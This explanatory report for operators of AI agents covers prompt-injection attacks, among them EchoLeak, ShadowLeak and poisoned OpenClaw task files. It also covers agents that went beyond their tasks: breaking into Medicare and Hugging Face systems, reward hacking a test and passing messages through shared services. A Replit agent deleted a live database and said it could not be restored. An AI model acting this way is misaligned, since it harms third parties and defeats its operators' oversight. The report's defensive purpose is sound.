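The advisory gives a severity of 10.0, the highest possible, and mentions no attacks. Version 0.39.1 fixes both faults. Google's GitHub component installs the newest version by default, but operators who have chosen a specific version must update it themselves. The advisory also warns that some jobs may fail silently once the list of commands takes effect.

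Google credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with the discovery. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found them in the vendors' own repositories, running default configurations, and that one untrusted issue could be enough to compromise an automated workflow. A vendor's own setup is evidently not safe to copy.

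### Assistants that read mail and documents on a provider's servers

Office assistants may have no shell or publishing token, but they can search a person's mail and files, which an attacker may want more than either.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's mail, documents and chats and giving relevant passages to a language model. Aim's attack began with an email from outside the company, which the employee did not have to open. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could retrieve the email together with confidential material. The email contained instructions for the model to include some of that material in the web address of an image. Her browser sent the data out when it displayed the answer and automatically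 loaded the image.

Microsoft had several controls meant to block such an attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but Aim evaded it by writing the email as though it were addressed to the human reader. Another filter removed links to outside sites but missed those written in an unusual way. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft services that could pass a request on to another site. As with Copilot Agent on GitHub, each control had a gap, and one message could get past all of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected.

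Radware, another security company, published a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak in September 2025. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches and reads for several minutes before writing a report, and that users could connect to Gmail. Radware sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting, then asked the agent to research the mailbox. The agent read the message, collected personal details from other emails, and sent them to Radware's server by requesting a web address with the details encoded in it. OpenAI had fixed the problem that summer, after Radware reported it privately.

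A company whose employee had fallen victim to ShadowLeak would have found nothing in its own network logs, because the theft never crossed its network. Three connections were involved:

- The employee's browser exchanged her question and the finished report with ChatGPT. This was the only connection that the company's firewall could see.
- OpenAI's servers fetched the mail from Google's servers.
- The agent's browsing tool, which also ran at OpenAI, contacted the attacker.

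In EchoLeak, by contrast, the request came from the employee's browser. Her company could have logged it, but the log would have shown a Microsoft address.

The company might have had other evidence of ShadowLeak. Google's record of connected applications could show that ChatGPT had read the mailbox, but the employee had authorised that. The malicious email would also still be in the mailbox, though someone would have to know to look for it. Only OpenAI could have recorded the outgoing request. Customers of such a service can control which accounts they connect and ask what the provider logs, but their own monitoring is of little use once the run has started.

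### Personal agents with memory and schedules

A job on GitHub usually ends within minutes, and GitHub then discards the machine, so attackers need something like Cline's shared cache to reach the next run. A personal agent that works around the clock keeps its notes and standing instructions on purpose, which makes it much easier for attackers to keep control of it.

OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, is the best-known example. Its owner can message it through WhatsApp or Telegram and leave it working all day. It wakes periodically to check a file called HEARTBEAT.md for tasks. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* demonstrates an attack on this file. When the agent visits a web page containing hidden instructions, they cause it to write the attacker's instructions into HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, the agent waits for commands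 from the attacker's server.

One successful injection is therefore enough to affect later runs. The model might have treated the attacker's text as untrusted while it was on a stranger's web page, but the text is now in a file that the agent reads for its owner's instructions. Closing the conversation or restarting the program does not remove it. Someone who examines a later run will see only an agent carrying out its task list, because the page that altered the list appears in the record of an earlier run. To clean up, the owner has to find every file the agent could have changed and restore it from a copy made before the attack.

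HiddenLayer's attack gets in through ordinary browsing and out through an ordinary network connection. No working barrier separated what the agent was allowed to write from what it would later obey. Zhang and colleagues described the same danger in agents' stored memory. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

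#### The planted AGENTS.md file

In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported a related attack on coding agents. Developers often put a file named AGENTS.md in a project to tell agents how to work on it, and an agent that starts in that folder reads the file and follows it. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says that Forever found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but told the agent to install a malicious npm package and send out session tokens, which let their holder use an account without a password.

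The package was about two years old and had gone unnoticed until then. Forever reproduced the attack on both Codex and Claude Code. It expects no patch from either vendor, because the agents did what their developers intended. The browser also worked as intended, since websites can save some kinds of file to Downloads without a click. The danger comes from combining a folder that websites can write to with a program that follows instructions in files in its folder.

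This report is stronger evidence of real attacks than the demonstrations, but it concerns only one customer. Forever could not determine how the file had reached the computer and only assumes that a compromised website put it there. Forever also says that it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage, but that does not make clear how much the customer's agent had already done.

Forever recommends reading any unfamiliar instruction file before an agent does and never starting an agent in the Downloads folder. It also recommends that users check whether someone has changed the address where their agent sends its model requests, and replace their tokens if so. An attacker who controls that address receives the token along with everything the agent sends.

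A person can follow this advice each time she opens an agent, but for a scheduled job someone has to decide in advance, and the safe choice is less obvious. A nightly agent that sorts downloaded invoices has to open the folder that Forever calls hostile. An agent that reviews pull requests has to open a stranger's files, which may include an AGENTS.md. Google's fix to Gemini CLI suggests an answer. The program now loads settings from a folder only if the operator has explicitly marked it as trusted. The agent can still read the other files as material to work on, though the model may still follow instructions it finds in them.

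### What the cases share and where they differ

Every one of these agents had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The stolen data left through ordinary channels, which were an issue, a review comment, a pull request, a download counter or an image in an answer. Several of these were part of the agent's work, and others were on a list of approved destinations, so a firewall that blocks unfamiliar sites would have stopped few of the thefts. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped most of the thefts on GitHub, where the job's own credentials were stolen. It would not have helped the mail assistants, because the stolen data was private mail that the user wanted them to read.

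The attacks also differ in how long the attacker must wait. On a public repository, he can usually start the agent himself, as often as he likes. EchoLeak needed an employee to ask a suitable question, ShadowLeak needed a user to set the agent to work on her mail, and the AGENTS.md attack needed someone to start an agent in the wrong folder. With OpenClaw, the attacker also has to wait for a user at first, but once he has altered the task file, the agent follows it on its own schedule.

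Some failures came from flaws in the software around the model, which ordinary software testing could have prevented but a better model would not have. The flawed permission check treated an app as trusted, and Gemini CLI treated an unknown folder as approved. Constantin describes a similar mistake in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. It waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake the click and make it read the user's mail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", this happened silently.

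Vendors were more willing to fix mistakes of this kind than to remove an agent's tools. Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 for flaws it rated 7.8 in severity and Guan $100 for one it rated 9.4. Different bounty rules may explain part of the gap. But in their replies to Guan, Anthropic and GitHub both treated prompt injection as a limitation of the product, which leaves the operator to deal with it.

How quickly a fix reaches users depends on where the agent runs. Microsoft and OpenAI could protect every customer at once by changing their own servers. A project on GitHub may keep using an old version or a copied example for years, and nobody can withdraw an instruction file already on someone's disk.

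Few attacks are known, but that is weak evidence that few have happened. Most of the cases come from companies that sell security services or from researchers paid for findings, who were looking for flaws rather than victims. Victims would also have trouble noticing an attack, because their systems would look normal if a key appeared in an unread log, a download count changed or a request was sent from a provider's server.

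## Unattended agents that exceeded their task without an attacker

Between April and July 2026, agents that no attacker had misled broke into other people's systems or interfered with them. Many had run into an obstacle during a task and looked for a way around it.

These research, training and evaluation agents ran at OpenAI, at Anthropic's testing partner, and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Some ran with safeguards switched off, and several were assigned to attack a simulated target. Their rates of misbehaviour therefore do not indicate how often a company's support or invoicing agent would misbehave. The cases still show operators what an agent can reach when a limit is missing, and how long the people running it can take to notice.

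### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research spending on medicines in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

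The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the data was aggregated.

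A human researcher who met the same refusal would probably have applied for access or done without the data. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone had planted an instruction, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to catch. An egress allowlist might not have helped either, because a list for an agent researching medical spending could reasonably include a Medicare statistics site. Distinguishing a legitimate visit from a break-in requires monitoring what the agent does at approved destinations.

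OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing the past activity of models in training. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government sites, including Medicare.

### Hugging Face and the warnings before it

The July break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI runs the test in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents looked online for the answers instead of solving the problems, and inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing the task as its designers intended.

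Agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It did not yet know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July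 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not open without internet access. The agent tried to get out through the internal service that supplied software packages, but failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on that service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and came to use the package service as a message board.

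The agents built the message board using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them to download packages. The credential also let them leave files for each other, so they needed no security flaw. When reviewing that permission, asking what else it allowed would have been more useful than asking what the agents needed it for, which had a sensible answer.

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on three occasions:

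- Around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later through a different weakness.

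The monitoring worked in June, two weeks before the break-in. The responders had the right explanation but let the run continue. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why the agents' messages to each other mattered. People who receive alerts also need a rule for when to stop the run.

No outsider wrote the messages, but OpenAI lists them among the causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence, because they led other agents away from their assigned goal. An operator who runs several agents with shared storage should therefore treat what one agent writes as untrusted input for the next.

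OpenAI argues that its products are better protected than its test environment. In a version of the test, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own measurement on one evaluation. A business that builds its own agent on the same model supplies its own instructions and software, so it cannot assume the same reduction.

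#### A wiki with an open edit button

Also in May, OpenAI agents doing timed web searches discovered they could write to DSEWiki, an old German-language programming wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) says OpenAI had meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents turned this site into a message board too, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. They kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages.

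The administrator could see the damage but had no way to stop its source. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Nolan (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

### Security tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes each one.

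The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it, and the model used what it had collected to get further into one security company's infrastructure. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and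 compromised one company's application.

The models differed in how they reacted to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, and continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. An operator cannot rely on the model to notice that it has left the test.

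Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Irregular found a similar case with OpenAI's models, which had also attacked a real website because it shared a name with the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) published an account of the case on 4 August.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not cover how they were allowed to use the open internet.

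AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19. Among other things, it registered accounts with outside companies and used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no real-world harm as far as AISI knows.

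About 8 per cent of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, while Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The figures differ so much partly because AISI included failed attempts while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, and partly because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Both rates depend on how these security tests were set up and what they counted, so neither can be used to estimate the rate for an agent doing ordinary work such as sorting invoices.

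### Damage within granted permissions

A business agent can do serious harm without breaking into anything if it already has permission to delete or change data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He said in public posts that, although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

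Lemkin's ban on changes was only a written instruction to the agent, which still had access to the live database and permission to delete data from it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction during development can destroy only test data.

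Lemkin was working with the agent at the time, so the run was not unattended. His presence did not prevent the deletion, but it meant that someone soon noticed the missing records and could try to restore them. A scheduled agent with the same access might delete records hours or days before anyone looked. The German wiki is a 2026 example of the same problem, since anyone could edit the site and the agents only had to use that access.

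### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The table shows the time from the event, or from its first day, until the people running the agent knew about it. For Hugging Face, that period ends on the day OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in.

| Case | Delay | What detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 (Australian time) | 54 days | OpenAI's review of past runs |
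| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | 9 days | Hugging Face caught the intrusion first; an OpenAI alert on 19 July led to the link |
| German wiki, from May 2026 | Unclear | The wiki's administrator was already deleting pages; Reuters made the case public |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic's review of past runs, after OpenAI's announcement |
| AISI's test, from 25 July 2026 | At most 3 days | AISI's security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its systems |
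| Replit, July 2025 | Probably hours | The user found data missing |

AISI responded fastest of the testers. Its security team started investigating because of an unusual flow of outgoing data, without needing to understand what the agents were trying to do, and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The two longest known delays ended only when a company went back through old records, long after the agents had finished.

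OpenAI has since added live monitoring to its training environments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds when a model uses the internet in an unauthorised way. He said this had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours when an agent got into a crime-statistics research database. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from the alarm, but either way the notice came far sooner than in the Medicare case.

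After finding the intrusion, OpenAI took another month to tell the Australian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the intrusion, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checks that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

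Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's staff had treated the intrusion as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, drawing on BBC coverage, reports that he said the company would now notify an affected party even before it fully understood what had happened. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar intrusions into Australian government sites.

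On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted the findings of a rapid government review. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, its 18 recommendations include compulsory incident reports within fixed time limits and a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Infobae reports that the government's statement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model counts as out of control.

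## How often injected instructions succeed, and how to test an agent before launch

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an agent follows an injected instruction. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents that describe their safety tests of a new model. Some rates count every attempt separately, while others give the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The second kind is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly, for example by opening fifty issues.

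### Rates for recent models

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and it reuses successful attacks as a benchmark. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, an attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of success within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent.

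OpenAI's newer model, Astra, is more resistant than Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts, on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. Sol's rate was 27.0 per cent in this test but 20.0 per cent in the test that gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0 per cent. The two tests were therefore not identical, and Astra's rate is not directly comparable with Opus 5's.

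Google's Gemini 4 models did best in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor that hides attacks in office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 2.4 per cent of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6 per cent against Astra and 10.0 per cent against Opus 5. The margins of error for Argon, Astra and Opus 5 overlap, so their order could be due to chance. The rate against xAI's Grok 4.5 was 91.4 per cent, too far above theirs for chance to explain the difference.

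Even models from one developer can rank differently on different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77 per cent) than against the less capable Terra (3.32) and Luna (2.94). On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three.

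How often injected instructions succeed depends at least as much on the kind of agent as on the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, and none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. The coding result is therefore almost no help in estimating the risk for an agent that clicks through web pages.

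The results of all these tests depend on who wrote the attacks and what they knew. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

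Participants could read the conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could revise their text after seeing the response. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also include every clumsy first draft, which lowers them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when Gray Swan used only attacks it considered "very strong", a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, about nine times the contest rate for the same model.

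### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks chosen before the defence was known, and a developer can train a model until it resists those attacks and others like them. An adaptive attacker studies what the defence blocks and tries something else. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences with a reported attack success rate of 0 per cent.

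The same thing happened in August 2026 to the automatic approvals in Claude Code's auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, which ran 72 test scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product, and it worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time. His sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it was clearly far from zero. His web page never told the model to do anything harmful, so a filter looking for malicious commands would have found none.

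Software can also adapt this way. OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to attack other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios it had not seen in training. Human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios.

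OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cutting an item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI does not make GPT-Red available to others.

Cisco compared single attempts with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate was higher in conversations for GPT-5.4 (24.7 per cent, up from 2.7) and Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2 per cent, up from 3.6). For Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent, so a model's single-attempt rate doesn't predict its rate in conversations. Cisco tested models in chat, not agents that read outside text. An attacker who sends an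 agent a single email may never see a reply, but one who posts on a public issue page can read the agent's comments and answer them.

Developers' own figures may also overstate how well a model resists injection. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then tests them with GPT-Red's attacks. In its indirect-injection tests, the attack success rate fell from 3.77 per cent for Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra, about an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was about threefold. The comparison is rough because the two tests count success differently, but training against one attacker may well help most against that attacker.

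More attacks do not necessarily make for better testing or training. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of successful attacks may consist of the same attack repeated.

A fixed test is still useful when the result is bad. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, a public set of injection tests. If old, published attacks succeed that often, the operator can tell there is a problem without testing new ones.

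### What input detectors add

An input detector is a classifier that flags or blocks incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. It can miss an attack or stop a harmless message. An operator needs to know how often each error happens, because a detector could catch every attack by blocking every message.

The benefit of safeguards varied widely in Anthropic's tests, which measured a model and all its safeguards together rather than a detector alone. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with an older set and 1.4 per cent with an improved set. VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the rate from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent for a browser agent using the later Opus 4.8. Safeguards helped much less in the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, where the chance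 of at least one success in 200 attempts fell from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

Lower attack success rates reduce losses, even though a persistent attacker needs only one attack to get through. If a criminal sends one injected email to each of 10,000 agents, he would take over about 800 of them at a success rate of 8.0 per cent and about 140 at 1.4 per cent. If he instead attacks one agent repeatedly, and each attempt is independent, he needs 9 attempts for an even chance of success at the higher rate and 50 at the lower. The extra attempts give the operator more opportunity to notice him. A detector is therefore worth adding to a design that stays secure even if the model follows injected instructions, but it cannot replace such a design.

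A detector may also wrongly block harmless messages, say ten in every thousand, and an unattended job has nobody present to release them. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured the same problem in a control that checks an agent's proposed actions instead of its input. Combined with a sandbox, the control reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent, but it also refused 11.1 per cent of benign tasks.

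### Repeated attempts and clean test results

If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63 per cent. Readers can compare this calculation with published test results.

| Test | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
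| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula gives too high a figure every time. One likely reason is that the one-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose attacks never work in half the scenarios and succeed 2 per cent of the time in the other half. The average is 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts in each scenario the attacker will have succeeded in about 43 per cent of them, rather than the 63 per cent the formula gives, and more attempts can never raise that above 50 per cent. An operator with a single agent can't rely on the lower figure, because that agent might be immune or might be one that 100 attempts would defeat 87 per cent of the time.

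It is less clear how much learning from failure raises attackers' success rate above what the formula predicts. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group did not visibly improve. Rehberger's result suggests that one skilled person concentrating on one product can improve. Attempts against different copies of an agent are also not independent. If a company runs the same agent for a hundred customers, an attack that works on one will probably work on many of the others.

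An agent can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable. If attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time, the probability that all the attacks in 300 independent runs fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. An operator who sees no successes in 300 runs can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. For other sample sizes with no successes, 3 divided by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit.

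The upper limit on the success rate depends on what counts as an independent run. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents powered by Astra, by sending them 16,600 attack emails, and none succeeded. Dividing 3 by 16,600 gives an upper limit of about 0.02 per cent per email. But OpenAI split the emails across 100 long runs of 166 attacks each, and an agent that has already detected several attacks may be more likely to resist the next. Counting each run as one trial gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent of runs containing a successful attack.

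Even a correctly calculated success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. No attack succeeded in 720 test runs of Claude Code's auto mode, which would put the rate below about 0.4 per cent. Yet Rehberger's attack, which was unlike any in the test set, usually worked.

### How common real attacks are

Check Point, a security company, detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, and in May they made up almost 1 per cent of all the prompts the company observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way.

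Check Point's figures describe the traffic it can see, which may not resemble traffic elsewhere. They count detections, not successful attacks, and a rise could partly reflect a better detector or customers running more agents. False alarms could also make up a large share of such a small total. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, about half of the detections in May would have been mistakes.

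Despite those limits, an operator can make a rough estimate. An agent that reads 200 emails a day, of which 1 per cent are attacks, receives 730 attacks a year. If these succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, as Gray Swan's did against Opus 5, the agent would follow one or two a year on average. Most real attacks are probably cruder than Gray Swan's, which would lower the number. The 1 per cent figure would not apply if a determined attacker targeted this agent.

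### A test before launch

Published attack success rates can help an operator choose a model, but only a test of the finished agent covers its particular prompt, tools and input. The operator should test a copy with the same model, settings and permissions, using dummy credentials and invented data. The settings need to match exactly because a single one can change the results. Cisco found that turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent.

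The next step is to list every place where outside text can enter. Besides messages and issues, these include web pages and their hidden text, attachments, file names, a project's instruction files, tool results, stored notes and messages from other agents. Previous incidents are a good source of places that people forget to list.

In each place, the tester plants a marker, a harmless instruction whose effect is easy to recognise. For an issue-triage agent with access to files and the web, the markers might be these:

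| Entry point | What the marker asks for | Where to look for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title | A label that plainly does not fit | The labels on the issue |
| Hidden comment in the issue body | A made-up word in the agent's reply | The posted comment |
| Instruction file in the project | An empty file with a distinctive name | The disk, before the machine shuts down |
| Web page the agent fetches | A request to a test server that the operator owns | The server's log |
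| Notes kept between runs | A new line in the task list | The notes, and what the next run does |

The tester should score these effects rather than the agent's account of them, because that account can hide a successful attack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack usually had to leave the agent's final answer looking innocent to count as successful. In one scenario, the agent marked an urgent email as read, then left it out of the summary it gave the user. A simple program can check most effects by comparing labels, files, outgoing requests and tool calls with what the task required. The tester should count attempts that a permission blocks separately, because the model still followed the marker.

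Each marker needs more than one run. Jing ran the same cases five times on each of three models, at the setting meant to make their output as consistent as possible, and repeated runs of a case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time. A claim about each entry point also requires enough runs at each one. If an operator spreads 300 runs evenly over ten entry points and no injection succeeds, each entry point has had only 30 runs, and the success rate at any one of them could still be as high as about 10 per cent. It makes sense to use most of the runs on the entry points where a successful injection would do the most damage.

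The markers should differ in approach as well as wording, and someone should try to improve the ones that fail. OpenAI automated this for dots. An attacking model repeatedly revised an email, using the agent's responses and tool calls as feedback, while the agent started each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones. The model made 2,638 attempts across 100 such chains of revisions, and none succeeded. Human testers still found weaknesses that led OpenAI to change when dots must ask for confirmation. The company says known vulnerabilities remain but typically take considerable preparation to exploit. A small team can at least have a colleague who did not build the agent spend a day attacking the copy.

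The test should also include ordinary input, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Two-thirds of the emails in OpenAI's large test of dots were harmless. The operator should record how many normal tasks the agent completes and how many it wrongly rejects.

A separate test replaces the model with a short script that requests every action the agent must never take, such as writing to a forbidden file or contacting an unlisted server. This shows whether the surrounding software would enforce its limits if an attacker fully controlled the agent. In his tests, Jing found four defects in his own control system that design review had missed. One of them made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall security figures.

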